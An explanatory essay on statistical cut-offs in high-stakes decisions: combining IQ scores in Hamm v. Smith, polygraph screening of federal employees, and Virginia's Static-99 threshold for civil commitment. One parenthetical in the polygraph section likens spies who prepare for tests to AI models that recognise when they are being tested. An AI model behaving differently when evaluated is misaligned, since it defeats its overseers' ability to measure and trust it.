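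In *Smith v. Campbell* (2021), District Court judge Callie Granade called it "a close case". She accepted that five scores above 70 tended to favour Alabama. But Smith had not scored consistently high enough for her to dismiss the 72 as an outlier or disregard the error range, so she also considered his daily life. A prison sergeant testified that Smith handed out trays, made lists and chatted sensibly about the news. Granade gave this little weight because the Supreme Court had warned in *Moore* against relying on strengths that prisoners develop in a controlled setting. She found that Smith had serious deficits from childhood and vacated the death sentence.

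A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, affirmed her ruling in 2023. It said Smith needed to prove only that the bottom of the error range for his lowest score was 70 or less. That score was 72, and subtracting the error of 3 points gives 69. This is a bad rule because the lowest of several scores is usually too low, so the rule would protect more people if they took more tests. With a standard error of 3, someone whose true score is 75 will average 71.5 on the worst of five tests, and subtracting another 3 gives 68.5.

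The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024 and asked whether the appeals court had meant that. The appeals court said it had not and that it had considered all the evidence "holistically". It again ruled for Smith.

### Five ways to combine five scores

Alabama then asked the Supreme Court to require some method that considers all the scores together. The State of Alabama's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2025) discusses five such methods and argues that Smith fails under each.

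| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Overlap of the error ranges, at ±5 points | 73 to 77 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 |
| Highest score | 78 |

Alabama defends using the highest score by arguing that nobody can fake being cleverer than he is, while tiredness, stress or lack of effort can lower a result. But luck can also raise a score. On tests with a standard error of 3, the highest of five scores will average 73.5 for someone whose true score is exactly 70, so this rule tends to overestimate ability, the opposite of the Eleventh Circuit's error. At the hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts said that Alabama's approach might look "a little results-oriented", according to Law360's *High Court Mulls IQ Standards In Death Penalty Cases*.

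The overlap method can make an estimate look more precise when the tests disagree more, because it keeps only the values that fall inside every score's range. If Smith's best score had been 82 instead of 78, the overlap would have shrunk to the single value 77.

The composite needs more explanation, since it is lower than the average of the scores that go into it. Joel Schneider, a psychologist, proposed treating several IQ tests as parts of one very large test. With n tests that correlate with one another at r, the formula is:

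Composite = 100 + (sum of the deviations from 100) ÷ √(n + n(n − 1)r)

Smith's deviations are −25, −26, −28, −22 and −26, which add up to −127. With five tests and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is √23, or about 4.8, and the composite is 100 − 26.5 = 73.5.

Dividing by 5 would give the ordinary average. The divisor is smaller because the tests don't correlate perfectly. Some people who do very badly on one test do better on the next, so averages over five tests cluster more closely around 100 than single scores do. About 4.5% of people would score 74.6 or lower on a single test, but only about 3.9% would average that low over five. The composite is the single-test IQ score that would be as rare as that average. If the tests correlated at only 0.8, Smith's composite would be 72.3. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation found published correlations of 0.88 and 0.90 for two pairs of his tests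 but none between the older tests and the newer ones, so the assumed correlation of 0.9 is partly a guess.

All five methods put Smith above 70, but they won't always give the same result. Suppose a defendant scores 68, 69, 70, 75 and 76. His median is 70 and his composite rounds to 70, so either method would meet Alabama's IQ requirement. His average is 71.6, his error ranges overlap from 71 to 73, and his highest score is 76, so he could be executed under any of these three methods.

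### The chance that the true score is 70 or less

A court deciding what is more likely than not needs a probability, and none of the five methods gives one. We can estimate one by first assuming that Smith is a random member of a population with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that each test has a reliability of 0.9. That is lower than the reliability implied by the standard errors in the table of his tests, but close to how well different IQ tests agree. The standard error is then 15 × √0.1, or 4.7 points.

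If the errors are independent, averaging five scores reduces the standard error to 4.7 ÷ √5, or 2.1 points. The best estimate of the true score is then 75.2, slightly closer to the population average than 74.6. A true score that rounds to 70 or less must be below 70.5, which is 2.2 standard errors below that estimate. The chance that the true score is that low is about 1%.

A similar calculation by the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation gives about 0.01%, which the foundation offers as an illustration, not as evidence. Its figure is smaller because it includes the error within each test but not the disagreement between tests. Both calculations also take the scores at face value, and there are at least three reasons not to.

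The first is the *Flynn effect*, the tendency of average performance on IQ tests to rise over the years. A publisher sets the score of 100 by testing a sample of people when the test is new. If the population later does better, someone who takes the old test is compared with a weaker group and scores too high. The manual for the test that Smith took in 1998 dates from 1981. If scores become inflated by 0.3 points a year, those 17 years added about 5 points, and his 72 should have been a 67.

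Granade declined to correct his scores for old norms, although she noted that doing so would probably lower them. She cited testimony that the research conflicts and that several agencies don't apply the correction, both fair reasons for caution. She also doubted that the correction was useful, because the standard error already allowed for an IQ of 69. That reason is weaker, because the standard error widens the range in both directions, while correcting for old norms moves the whole range down.

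People may also do better on a test because they have taken a similar one before. This *practice effect* was probably small for Smith, whose tests were at least three years apart. When he repeated the same test at school, he scored a point lower.

The third problem is that errors may not be independent. If something about Smith or the tests distorted every score in the same way, averaging wouldn't remove it. The Court had raised this possibility in *Hall*. Alabama replied that different examiners, using different tests over decades, had all obtained similar scores, and that Smith had identified no common flaw. That is reasonable, but a common flaw would also make the scores agree. Such a flaw could have lowered his scores as easily as raised them, so it adds uncertainty without favouring either side.

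These are the chances of a true score of 70 or less under different assumptions. The corrections of 1 point for practice and 3 points for ten-year-old norms are assumed averages across the five tests.

| Correction | Independent errors | Half the error variance shared | Composite, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Practice | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Ageing norms | 21% | 21% | 40% |
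| Both | 36% | 29% | 59% |

The last column is higher because the composite restores a scale on which 70 marks roughly the lowest 2% of people. The starting assumption also matters, because Smith was not a random member of the population. His school had classed him as "educable mentally retarded" in the seventh grade. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation also tried a starting average of 70 with a standard deviation of 10, as a fair guess about a struggling pupil before any testing. With both corrections, this assumption raises the figure from 36% to 49%.

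Every method of analysing the recorded scores favours Alabama, but modest corrections to the scores can raise the probability that Smith is disabled from very low to 50%. If that probability is 1%, sparing him is the better course only if executing a disabled man is more than 99 times as bad as sparing one who is eligible for execution, whereas at 21% it is enough for it to be four times as bad.

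### A dismissal and three opinions

On 21 May 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court said in one sentence that it should not have taken the case. That left the lower courts' judgment in place, so Smith's death sentence remains vacated. Four justices dissented. Of the five in the majority, only Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson gave reasons.

Sotomayor's concurrence, which Jackson joined, is mostly about what the Court could responsibly decide. Alabama, Smith and the federal government all agreed that the Constitution prescribes no formula for combining scores. Alabama had not asked the trial judge to use one, and no expert, including Alabama's own, had calculated an average, a median or a composite. As far as Sotomayor could tell, no legislature or appeals court had adopted the rule Alabama wanted. She also saw little sign of confusion in the lower courts, where Smith's lawyers had found 43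 relevant cases in twelve years.

She defended Granade's approach on the merits. *Hall* and *Moore* both involved several scores above 70, and in both the Court required judges to consider other evidence. A handbook from the American Psychological Association advises clinicians to look at each score's error range and then use judgement to interpret the scores together, which is roughly what the experts did. In her view, Granade had weighed conflicting testimony without marking down any score, and an appeals court should overturn a finding reached that way only if it is clearly wrong.

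Sotomayor also warned that the statistics are disputed. She cited disability organisations that say that when all of someone's scores are low, the true score may be lower still, because of regression to the mean. They are right that a composite of those scores can be lower still. But regression to the mean moves the estimate of a true score the other way, towards 100, as in the calculation above. This confusion lends some support to her point that the Court should wait for a case in which experts have argued the matter before a trial judge.

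In a dissent that Clarence Thomas joined in full, Samuel Alito argued that the Court had already accepted a cut-off of 70 so long as judges allow for measurement error, and that it should have told them how to handle multiple scores. He endorsed using a composite score, the median score if the error ranges overlap, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Roberts and Neil Gorsuch joined this part of the dissent, but not his criticism of how the lower courts handled Smith's scores.

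That attack is strong on the statistics. A true score is less likely to lie at the bottom of an error range than in the middle. Alito imagines a pupil with eleven scores from the 80s to 100 and a single 71, who would have met the IQ requirement under the Eleventh Circuit's first rule. He points out that the court's second decision found only that Smith's true score "could be" 70 or less, when Smith had to prove that it was. He also thinks that inferring a lower IQ from Smith's trouble with shopping and bank accounts breached *Moore*, since that too moves a score within its range on the basis of personal facts. Sotomayor answers that Granade used those facts to judge Smith's intellectual functioning as a whole.

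Alito is less convincing when he says that higher scores deserve more trust because there is "no reason why" a test would overestimate intelligence, a claim he takes from a psychiatric textbook. Outdated norms and practice from earlier tests can both raise a score, and his opinion discusses neither.

Thomas's separate dissent asks the Court to overrule *Atkins*. He reads the Eighth Amendment as a ban on cruel methods of punishment, regardless of the intelligence of the person punished. Common law exempted people it called "idiots", but they could not tell good from evil, and the Court has put their IQs at around 25. The examiner at Smith's trial said that Smith knew right from wrong, and he later tested at an 11th-grade reading level. Thomas adds that *Atkins* has proved unworkable and that it demeans people with mild disabilities by grouping them with those who could not have known better.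 Someone who rejects his reading of the Constitution can still accept part of his argument, because knowing right from wrong bears on blame more directly than an IQ does.

### A number or a judgement

The argument for a numerical cut-off is that it treats people alike and lets a higher court check the result. Alito predicts that without one, a defendant's life will depend on which expert the judge believes. Granade had said the same about Smith's case. The State of Alabama also describes how weak the other evidence can be. Courts ask a prisoner's mother and childhood friends how well he cooked or shopped decades earlier, then try to draw conclusions from the fact that he could fry chicken but had never taken a taxi.

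Clinicians reply that the tests leave out much of what the diagnosis covers. According to the standard psychiatric manual, a person with an IQ above 70 may have such severe problems with social judgement and daily tasks that he functions like someone with a lower score. Disability groups argue in The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith* (2025) that having several scores doesn't remove the need to assess these problems. Alabama itself cites evidence that people with IQs of 75 to 85 often manage daily life no better than people with IQs of 55 to 75. It infers that daily functioning is a poor guide to IQ, but the same evidence equally implies that a line at 70 separates people who function in much the same way.

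Both sides have to rely on some judgement. A numerical rule is predictable only after a state has said which method it will use and whether it will correct for old norms. Alabama declined to name a single method, and Alito would accept any reasonable one, including an expert's impression of where the scores cluster. An expert's choice of method also doesn't determine which side they support. Alito recommends Schneider's composite, but Schneider advised the American Psychological Association (2025) on its brief for Smith, as disclosed by McGrew (2025), another of its advisers.

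A sensible compromise is to fix the method in advance and decide a claim on the score alone only when its error range excludes 70. Alito proposes something close to this for composite scores, under which a court could reject a claim unless the range reaches 70 or below. The result still depends on what counts as error. With only the standard errors listed for each of Smith's tests, the 95% range around his composite is about 71 to 76, and Alabama could execute him. If disagreement between the tests also counts, as it does with a reliability of 0.9, the range is about 69 to 78, and the court would have to consider evidence about his daily life.

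## Polygraph screening of employees

A spy who takes a polygraph test has a motive to pass, unlike Joseph Smith, who had a motive to do badly on some of his IQ tests. Spies are also much rarer than people with an IQ below 70. Either fact would make it hard to find spies by polygraph, even if the test were fairly good at telling liars from truthful people in other settings.

In 1988 Congress sharply limited employers' use of polygraphs, largely because of doubts about their validity for screening, but it exempted government agencies. Eleven federal agencies were using polygraphs to screen staff when the National Research Council published *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by a committee of scientists.

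### What the examiner infers

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance while someone answers yes-or-no questions. In one widely used format, examiners infer deception by comparing the responses to relevant questions, such as whether the employee has ever passed on classified information, with the responses to comparison questions, such as whether the employee has ever stolen something small from work. The theory is that nearly everyone is uneasy about petty theft, so a loyal employee will react more strongly to the question about theft, and a spy to the one about classified information.

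Loyal employees may also react strongly to the question about secrets because they fear losing their jobs. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may produce the responses expected of liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. The test therefore picks up fear as well as deception, which is another example of Messick's second kind of fault.

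Examiners usually score the responses from −3 to +3, add up the scores and apply a cut-off. The National Research Council points out that the cut-off is a policy choice. It found little awareness of this in the agencies. It also describes an experiment in which six experienced interpreters read the charts of the same 30 people, half of them guilty of a mock crime, and rated their confidence in each person's guilt. With the same cut-off on this rating scale, one interpreter would have called 27% of the innocent people deceptive and another 76%.

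### Screening without a known event

An investigator's question such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" is about one act, and the employee knows the answer. A screening question may cover a whole career, so one employee may react because they remember carrying a classified report down a corridor without wrapping it properly, while a colleague who did the same has forgotten it. Investigators of a known event can also test for *concealed information* by checking whether a suspect reacts to details that only the culprit would know. Screeners can't do this because they have no event to take the details from.

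Screeners may not agree on what they are looking for. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told the committee that their programme looked for serious security breaches, not minor ones. Of the first 2,000 people tested, 85 reacted strongly enough to need further testing, and the department cleared all 85 after they admitted minor infractions. If the target was serious breaches, and none of the 85 was hiding one, all of them were false positives. But some of the programme's representatives counted them as successes because each had admitted something. The committee had often heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction, so examiners might have got similar admissions by pressing the people who passed.

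Screening applicants requires another inference, for example from a lie about past drug use to a risk of future spying. The committee found neither a plausible theory nor any evidence connecting the two.

### The evidence on accuracy

The committee found 57 studies good enough to estimate accuracy, although most of the relevant research fell below the standard that the main US science funders normally require. Fifty of the 57 were laboratory studies, typically of mock crimes, and covered 3,099 examinations. The other seven covered 582 examinations from real investigations.

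The National Research Council measured accuracy with an index that does not depend on where the cut-off is. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field, and the middle half of all results fell between 0.81 and 0.91. With a cut-off that is equally accurate for liars and truthful people, an index of 0.90 means that the test classifies about 82% of each group correctly, not 90%. Among studies in which about 10% of truthful people were wrongly flagged, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

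These figures are probably too high. Students in a mock crime have little to lose, and laboratory examiners work under unusually good conditions. In the field, researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was lying, and examiners press for confessions from people who fail. The data may therefore leave out guilty people who pass and innocent people who fail. The committee concluded that polygraphs do much better than chance, but are far from perfect, when the test concerns a specific incident and the person has no training in beating it. It thought polygraphs were almost certainly less accurate in screening. Only four of the 57 studies simulated screening, and even those had people lie about a recent, specific act.

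Polygraph proponents now claim that the comparison-question method is at least 90% accurate, but its error rate is still unknown, according to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), an update of an earlier review.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To illustrate the effect of a cut-off, the National Research Council used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The last column is calculated from the Council's figures.

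| Cut-off set to catch | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 50% of spies | 5 | 340 | 5 | 1.4% |
| 20% of spies | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

If half the people tested were guilty, as may be true of criminal suspects, 83% of those who failed at the most sensitive cut-off would be guilty. The difference comes entirely from the base rate.

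The calculation assumes that scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for spies and one for everyone else, and that nobody tries to beat the test. The National Research Council warns against taking the exact numbers literally but doubts that any credible alternative to the bell curves would change their order of magnitude. The assumed accuracy is deliberately generous. With an index of 0.80, about 3,600 loyal employees would fail under the same model in order to catch the eight spies. The number of spies is invented, since nobody knows the real one, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If 100 of the 10,000 were spies, about 95% of those who failed at the most sensitive cut-off would still be loyal.

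A more suspicious cut-off catches more spies, but the number of loyal employees who fail for each extra spy caught also rises. Moving from the bottom row of the table to the middle one catches three more spies and fails about 100 more loyal employees for each. Moving from the middle row to the top one catches another three and fails about 420 more loyal employees for each.

Under the rule for weighing errors, denying a clearance to everyone who fails at the most sensitive cut-off is reasonable if missing a spy is at least 200 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a loyal employee. It might well be that bad if the spy has access to nuclear secrets. But rejecting loyal people also damages security, because the agency loses their skills and may deter other good candidates from applying. The rule compares rejection with doing nothing, and an agency can also investigate the people who fail. Its investigators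 would then have 1,606 people to look into, which leaves less time for each of the eight spies among them. At one point the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers concerned were in practice suspended, sometimes for years.

Several agencies seemed to avoid this by failing very few people, although the committee had only anecdotal evidence of where each one set its cut-off. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, 3% of the people tested reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. A cut-off that few people fail spares loyal employees, but passing is then very weak evidence of loyalty. In the bottom row of the table, passing the test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. The test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, whereas declaring everybody loyal without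 testing anyone would classify 99.9% correctly. Nevertheless, the committee found that many security officials believed a pass "cleared" an employee. It thought that Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), could have taken three such tests in 15 years without being caught before he had done considerable damage.

### Test-takers who want to pass

A calculation based on ordinary liars may also overstate how many spies would fail. People can deliberately alter every response that a polygraph records, and existing research gave the National Research Council reason to worry that they can learn to do so successfully. Nobody had established how often examiners would notice. The council's committee asked federal agencies for classified research on this question, but the agencies produced none.

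Spies have the best reason to prepare, and perhaps a foreign service to help them. If preparation halved their chance of failing, the most sensitive cut-off would catch four spies instead of eight and still fail 1,598 loyal employees. A validation study wouldn't reveal this unless its liars had prepared as well as real spies do. (Developers have a similar problem with AI models that recognise when they are being tested.)

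### Can deterrence justify acting on the score?

The agencies reply that a polygraph can be useful even if it is a poor detector. People who expect it to expose them may confess, behave better or look for another job. The committee heard that Soviet handlers had told John Walker, a Navy spy who pleaded guilty in 1985, to refuse any promotion that required a polygraph test. If that is true, the test kept Walker out of a higher post, but he still spied from a lower one. The National Research Council thought some deterrent effect was likely but found no direct research on its size.

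There is better evidence that polygraph testing prompts confessions, but this doesn't show that the polygraph can detect lies. In a 1978 experiment, researchers gave students improper advance information about a classroom test and later asked whether they had received any. One student in 20 admitted it under ordinary questioning, compared with 13 in 20 among those attached to a fake lie detector. An agency that obtains a true confession this way can deny a clearance based on the confession, without relying on the score.

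Deterrence is a better argument for acting on the score itself, because people may stop fearing a test if no one ever loses a job over it. But if a failed test leads to an investigation, a spy already has reason to fear failing, since the investigation could find real evidence, while a loyal employee has less to fear. If the agency instead denies clearances on the score alone, it treats spies and loyal employees who fail alike, and the loyal ones lose their clearances to preserve other people's belief in the test. The same argument would justify denying clearances based on the fake machine's readings, as long as the staff didn't know it was fake.

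The agencies' other reply, that the polygraph is one input among several, is more persuasive. At the most sensitive cut-off, a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (80% against 16%), so a failed test multiplies the odds of guilt by five. If other evidence had already put the chance of guilt at 20%, a failure would raise it to 56%. With no other evidence, it would raise the chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 200. So a failed test could reasonably decide a case when the other evidence is already strong, but it isn't enough on its own.

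This works only if the polygraph adds information to the other evidence, and an examiner who knows an employee's file may let it influence the score. The National Research Council found no study of whether polygraphs improve on background checks and interviews, and no written standard for combining them. When it asked for the Energy Department's manual on combining them, officials first said the manual was privileged and later said it was still being written. The council's committee recommended using a failed test, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500.

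### What follows a failed test

The US government's written policy largely follows that recommendation. Henderson (2017), a former clearance investigator, notes in *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* that Defense Department policy and the national clearance guidelines both prohibit adverse action based solely on polygraph results. However, the guidelines' wording is open to interpretation. Bigley (2018), in *ODNI Must Clarify Polygraph Policy*, complained that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had not explained what counts as a "polygraph technical call", which cannot support a denial alone, or as "adjudicatively significant information", which can. *New Polygraph Policy Issued* (Hakamaa, 2015) explains that employees may also face an adverse decision without failing the test, if they refuse it, do not cooperate or try to defeat it.

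Agencies can be harsher in practice than their rules. O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA and oversaw vetting there, writes in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that he knows of agencies that halted clearances because an applicant had reacted to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, although nobody ever documented any disqualifying behaviour. If an application stalls, the applicant may never receive a formal denial to contest.

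Agencies still retest many people with top-secret access every few years. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration also used polygraphs widely to look for leaks to the press. Swan, Entous and Haberman reported in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that in 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff and asked whether they had given journalists classified information, including details of munitions shortages during the Iran war. Two sources told CBS News that nobody had failed the questions about leaks (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*).

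The polygraph is better suited to leak inquiries than to routine screening, because investigators can ask about a known disclosure and few people had access to the information. But the low base rate is still a problem if, say, only one of 50 people is the leaker. If the test has an accuracy index of 0.90 and the cut-off gives an 80% chance of catching the leaker, about eight innocent people will also fail, so anyone who fails has only about a 9% chance of being the leaker. A strict cut-off raises that to about 50%, but the leaker then has an 80% chance of passing.

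In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director of strategy. An unnamed official said that Sylvia had failed three polygraph tests and had leaked classified information. In CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws*, two other Pentagon sources agreed that the removal was related to the tests but denied that he had leaked secrets. However, according to Axios, an internal report recorded an admission. An admission would matter far more than the tests. Without one, three failures are less convincing than they sound, because someone who has already failed twice has more reason to be nervous, so the tests' errors are unlikely to be independent.

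The consequences of a failure can also depend on who fails. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, allegedly failed a polygraph after asking for access to highly sensitive intelligence. The agency put six officials on leave and investigated them over the test. It later cleared them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Drops Probe Into Officials Over Polygraph Dispute*.

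Courts are more cautious. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that kept polygraph results out of military trials, because scientists disagreed about whether the test was valid. A court martial therefore could not consider a failed test, even if an officer had already lost his post because of it.

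## Risk scores and the detention of sex offenders after prison

In some American states, a court can detain a sex offender who has served his full sentence because of crimes he might commit in future. This is called *civil commitment*, and in 2011 twenty states had such programmes for "sexually violent predators". Virginia was the only one whose statute named a test and a cut score for choosing which prisoners to consider for commitment, according to JLARC's *Review of the Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators* (2012), a study by the state legislature's audit commission.

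The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the detention of sex offenders after prison in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), by five votes to four. Leroy Hendricks had molested children over several decades and said that only his death would be sure to stop him. The Court accepted the Kansas law because it required evidence of past sexual violence and of a present "mental abnormality" or personality disorder that made it hard for the offender to control himself. It held that the detention was not a second punishment, as long as treatment was the main aim and detainees could leave once they were no longer dangerous. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), it added that the loss of control need not be total.

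Neither decision sets a minimum probability of a new offence. The Code of Virginia's *Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators* does not set one either. Its test is whether an abnormality or disorder makes the offender "likely to engage in sexually violent acts".

### Ten items from a file

The test in Virginia's statute was the Static-99, an *actuarial* instrument that works much like an insurer's tables. Its developers followed groups of released sex offenders, found which facts distinguished the men who reoffended from those who didn't, and assigned points to those facts.

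| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged under 25 | 1 |
| Never lived with a lover for two years | 1 |
| Convicted of non-sexual violence along with the current sex offence | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 1 |
| Earlier charges or convictions for sex offences | 0 to 3 |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 1 |
| Any conviction for a sex offence without contact | 1 |
| Any victim outside the family | 1 |
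| Any victim who was a stranger | 1 |
| Any male victim | 1 |

Suppose a man has raped a woman he didn't know. He gets one point for being 24, one for never having lived with a partner, one for an earlier sex offence conviction, and two for the victim, because she was both a stranger and outside his family. His total of 5 would have been enough to send him for review in Virginia. A man of 25 with the same record would have scored 4 and been released at the end of his sentence.

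A trained user can score the test from a file in less than an hour without meeting the offender. This prevents him from lowering his score by lying, as he might in an interview, but it also means that admissions of risk don't count. JLARC describes a prisoner who told a counsellor that he was still attracted to children and feared he couldn't control himself after release. He scored 3, and the state had to let him go. The score is also based on convictions and court dates rather than crimes. The "Charlottesville Rapist" attacked women over ten years, but a court convicted and sentenced him for all the attacks in one proceeding, and officials estimated that he would score below 5.

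### Virginia's score of five

When Virginia took its first detainee in 2003, it used an older test called the RRASOR, and prisoners needed a score of 4 to qualify for review. Judge W. Allan Sharrett explained this rule in a later case about a man named Squire, who had scored 1 in 2004 and gone free. Squire returned to prison after a 2006 arrest for attempted breaking and entering, and he faced review again under a different test. He argued that his old score gave him a right to liberty, but Sharrett rejected the argument.

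In 2006 the legislature replaced the RRASOR with the Static-99 and set the cut-off at 5, or 4 for certain offences against children under 13. The share of prisoners leaving after a qualifying offence who met the cut-off rose from 5–7% a year to 22–26%. JLARC puts the increase in eligible offenders at 450%. The legislature also expanded the list of qualifying crimes from four to 28, but this had a much smaller effect.

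Commitments rose from about ten a year in 2003–2006 to about 57 a year in 2007–2010. The state had given its detention centre $5.8 million in the 2005 financial year, and by 2011 the centre was spending $24.5 million, or about $91,000 per detainee. A new building had cost another $62 million. Only 10% of the 2011 spending went on treatment, which seems to conflict with the Supreme Court's condition that treatment be the main aim, although some security staff also helped detainees with daily life. Few people left the centre; in 2009 it took in 63 people, while six left or died.

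A prisoner who scored 5 went through several more steps before he could be detained after prison. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviewed him, and a committee of seven officials spent 15 to 20 minutes reading his file before discussing it. The attorney general then decided whether to go to court, where the state had to prove its case by "clear and convincing" evidence. The court reviewed each commitment yearly for five years and every two years after that.

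The state scored 3,140 prisoners between 2006 and mid-2011, and 743 met the cut-off. Courts found about 40% of those 743 to be predators. They found none among the prisoners below the cut-off, because the law did not allow anyone to examine those prisoners further.

### Good ranking, wrong probability

The usual measure of how well a risk score ranks people is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which the National Research Council also used for polygraphs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. Studies of the Static-99 typically find an AUC of about 0.7, well below the AUC of polygraphs in laboratory studies.

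A test can rank people well and still give the wrong probability for each of them. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas *calibration* is how closely the probability attached to a score matches the share of people with that score who reoffend. Applying the developers' 2008 reoffending rates to Virginia's 3,140 prisoners gives an AUC of 0.68. If all those rates were twice the true figures, the real AUC would still be 0.67, but the state would be detaining people based on twice their actual risk.

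When Virginia adopted the cut-off in 2006, the developers estimated that a man who scored 5 had a 32% chance of reoffending within five years. In 2008 they revised this to 17%. In 2009 they released the Static-99R, which adjusts the score for age more carefully. A score of 5 on this version corresponded to an 11% chance in an ordinary sample of offenders. One developer told JLARC that the high original figures were "a fluke in the data". Reoffending had probably fallen as well, since some of the men in the original samples had left custody decades earlier.

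The next table applies the developers' two sets of rates for the original test to Virginia's prisoners. It is an illustration, because nobody had measured the rates in Virginia.

| Expected to reoffend within five years | 2006 rates | 2008 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 743 who met the cut-off | 259 (35%) | 158 (21%) |
| Of the 2,397 who did not | 264 (11%) | 187 (8%) |

On the newer rates, the state would refer nearly five men for each one who went on to reoffend, and more than half of the reoffenders would score too low for review. These rates count only offences that come to official notice within five years, and many victims never report a sex offence. The true risk is therefore higher, but nobody can say by how much for a given score.

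Reoffending rates also differ between groups of offenders in the same period. *Absolute Recidivism Rates Predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R Sex Offender Risk Assessment Tools Vary Across Samples* (Helmus, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) combined results for about 8,000 offenders. The test ranked people about equally well from sample to sample, but the share who reoffended at a given score varied a great deal. The test's developers had already responded by publishing separate five-year rates for different kinds of offender.

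| Static-99R score | Ordinary sample | Selected for treatment | High risk or need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| 5 | 11% | 16% | 25% |
| 8 | 24% | 31% | 45% |

In every column, a man who scores 5 is a little more than twice as likely to reoffend as one who scores 2. But the risk for a man who scores 5 is 11% in one column and 25% in another, and an evaluator has to decide which group he resembles. The estimate can therefore more than double depending on the evaluator's opinion, even though it looks like a measurement. The developers admitted that evaluators found this decision hard.

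Under the rule for weighing errors, detaining someone with a 32% chance of reoffending is reasonable if releasing a man who reoffends is at least twice as bad as detaining one who would not have. At 11%, it has to be at least eight times as bad. Virginia's legislators might have accepted the second ratio, but they never had to consider it, because the cut-off in the statute stayed at 5 while the risk associated with that score changed.

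A fair reply is that the score only led to a review, which costs the prisoner much less than detention, so a low cut-off is reasonable. That would be a good answer if the later steps had picked out the more dangerous men. But among prisoners scored in the thirteen months from October 2008, evaluators judged 60% of those with scores of 4 to 6 to be predators, compared with 70% of those who scored 7 or more. (The evaluators also had to look for a mental disorder, which the Static-99 doesn't measure, so they shouldn't have followed the score exactly.)

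JLARC estimated that of at least 275 men whom the state referred after the newer figures became available, 224 would have fallen below a more current cut-off of 7, which it treated as comparable to the old 5. The state had already detained 30 of the 224 and was likely to detain another 25. JLARC's choice of 7 was cautious, because a score of 7 on the Static-99R corresponds to a risk of 19%, and only a score of about 9 would have matched the original 32%.

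The statute allowed a "comparable, scientifically validated instrument". Although the agencies knew about the updates, they said the law did not let them switch, because they thought the Static-99R was neither comparable nor sufficiently validated. But Karl Hanson, who had helped develop both tests, told JLARC that it would be hard to find a credible expert who preferred the old one.

### A misleading margin of error

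JLARC also makes a weaker criticism, that scores of 4 and 5 barely distinguish one man's risk from another's. It reports that a man who scores 5 may have a risk anywhere between 4% and 92%, and a man who scores 4 between 3% and 91%. The figures come from Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), who argued that margins this wide make such tests useless for individuals. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), by the statisticians Imrey and Dawid, examines the long dispute that followed.

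The margin is wide because it is calculated for a sample of one person. In the sample that Hart and his colleagues used, 40% of the men who scored 5 had reoffended. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, gives a range of 31% to 50% for a group of about 100 people and 4% to 92% for one person. The range would be wide for an excellent test too. If 90% of a group reoffended, the formula would give each member a range from 17% to almost 100%.

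The individual margin therefore doesn't show that scores of 4 and 5 carry the same risk. Men with the same score differ in risk because the test leaves out a great deal about them, and measuring those differences would require more information about each man.

### Evaluators and the side that hires them

Virginia's evaluators also differed in how often they judged men to be predators. JLARC found that one did so for 33 of 44 men (75%), another for 14 of 49 (29%) and a third for 11 of 39 (28%). Evaluators chose their cases by location and schedule, so their mix of prisoners may have differed, but JLARC looked for a pattern in the types of offender and found none. The differences mattered because courts agreed about 90% of the time when an evaluator judged a man to be a predator.

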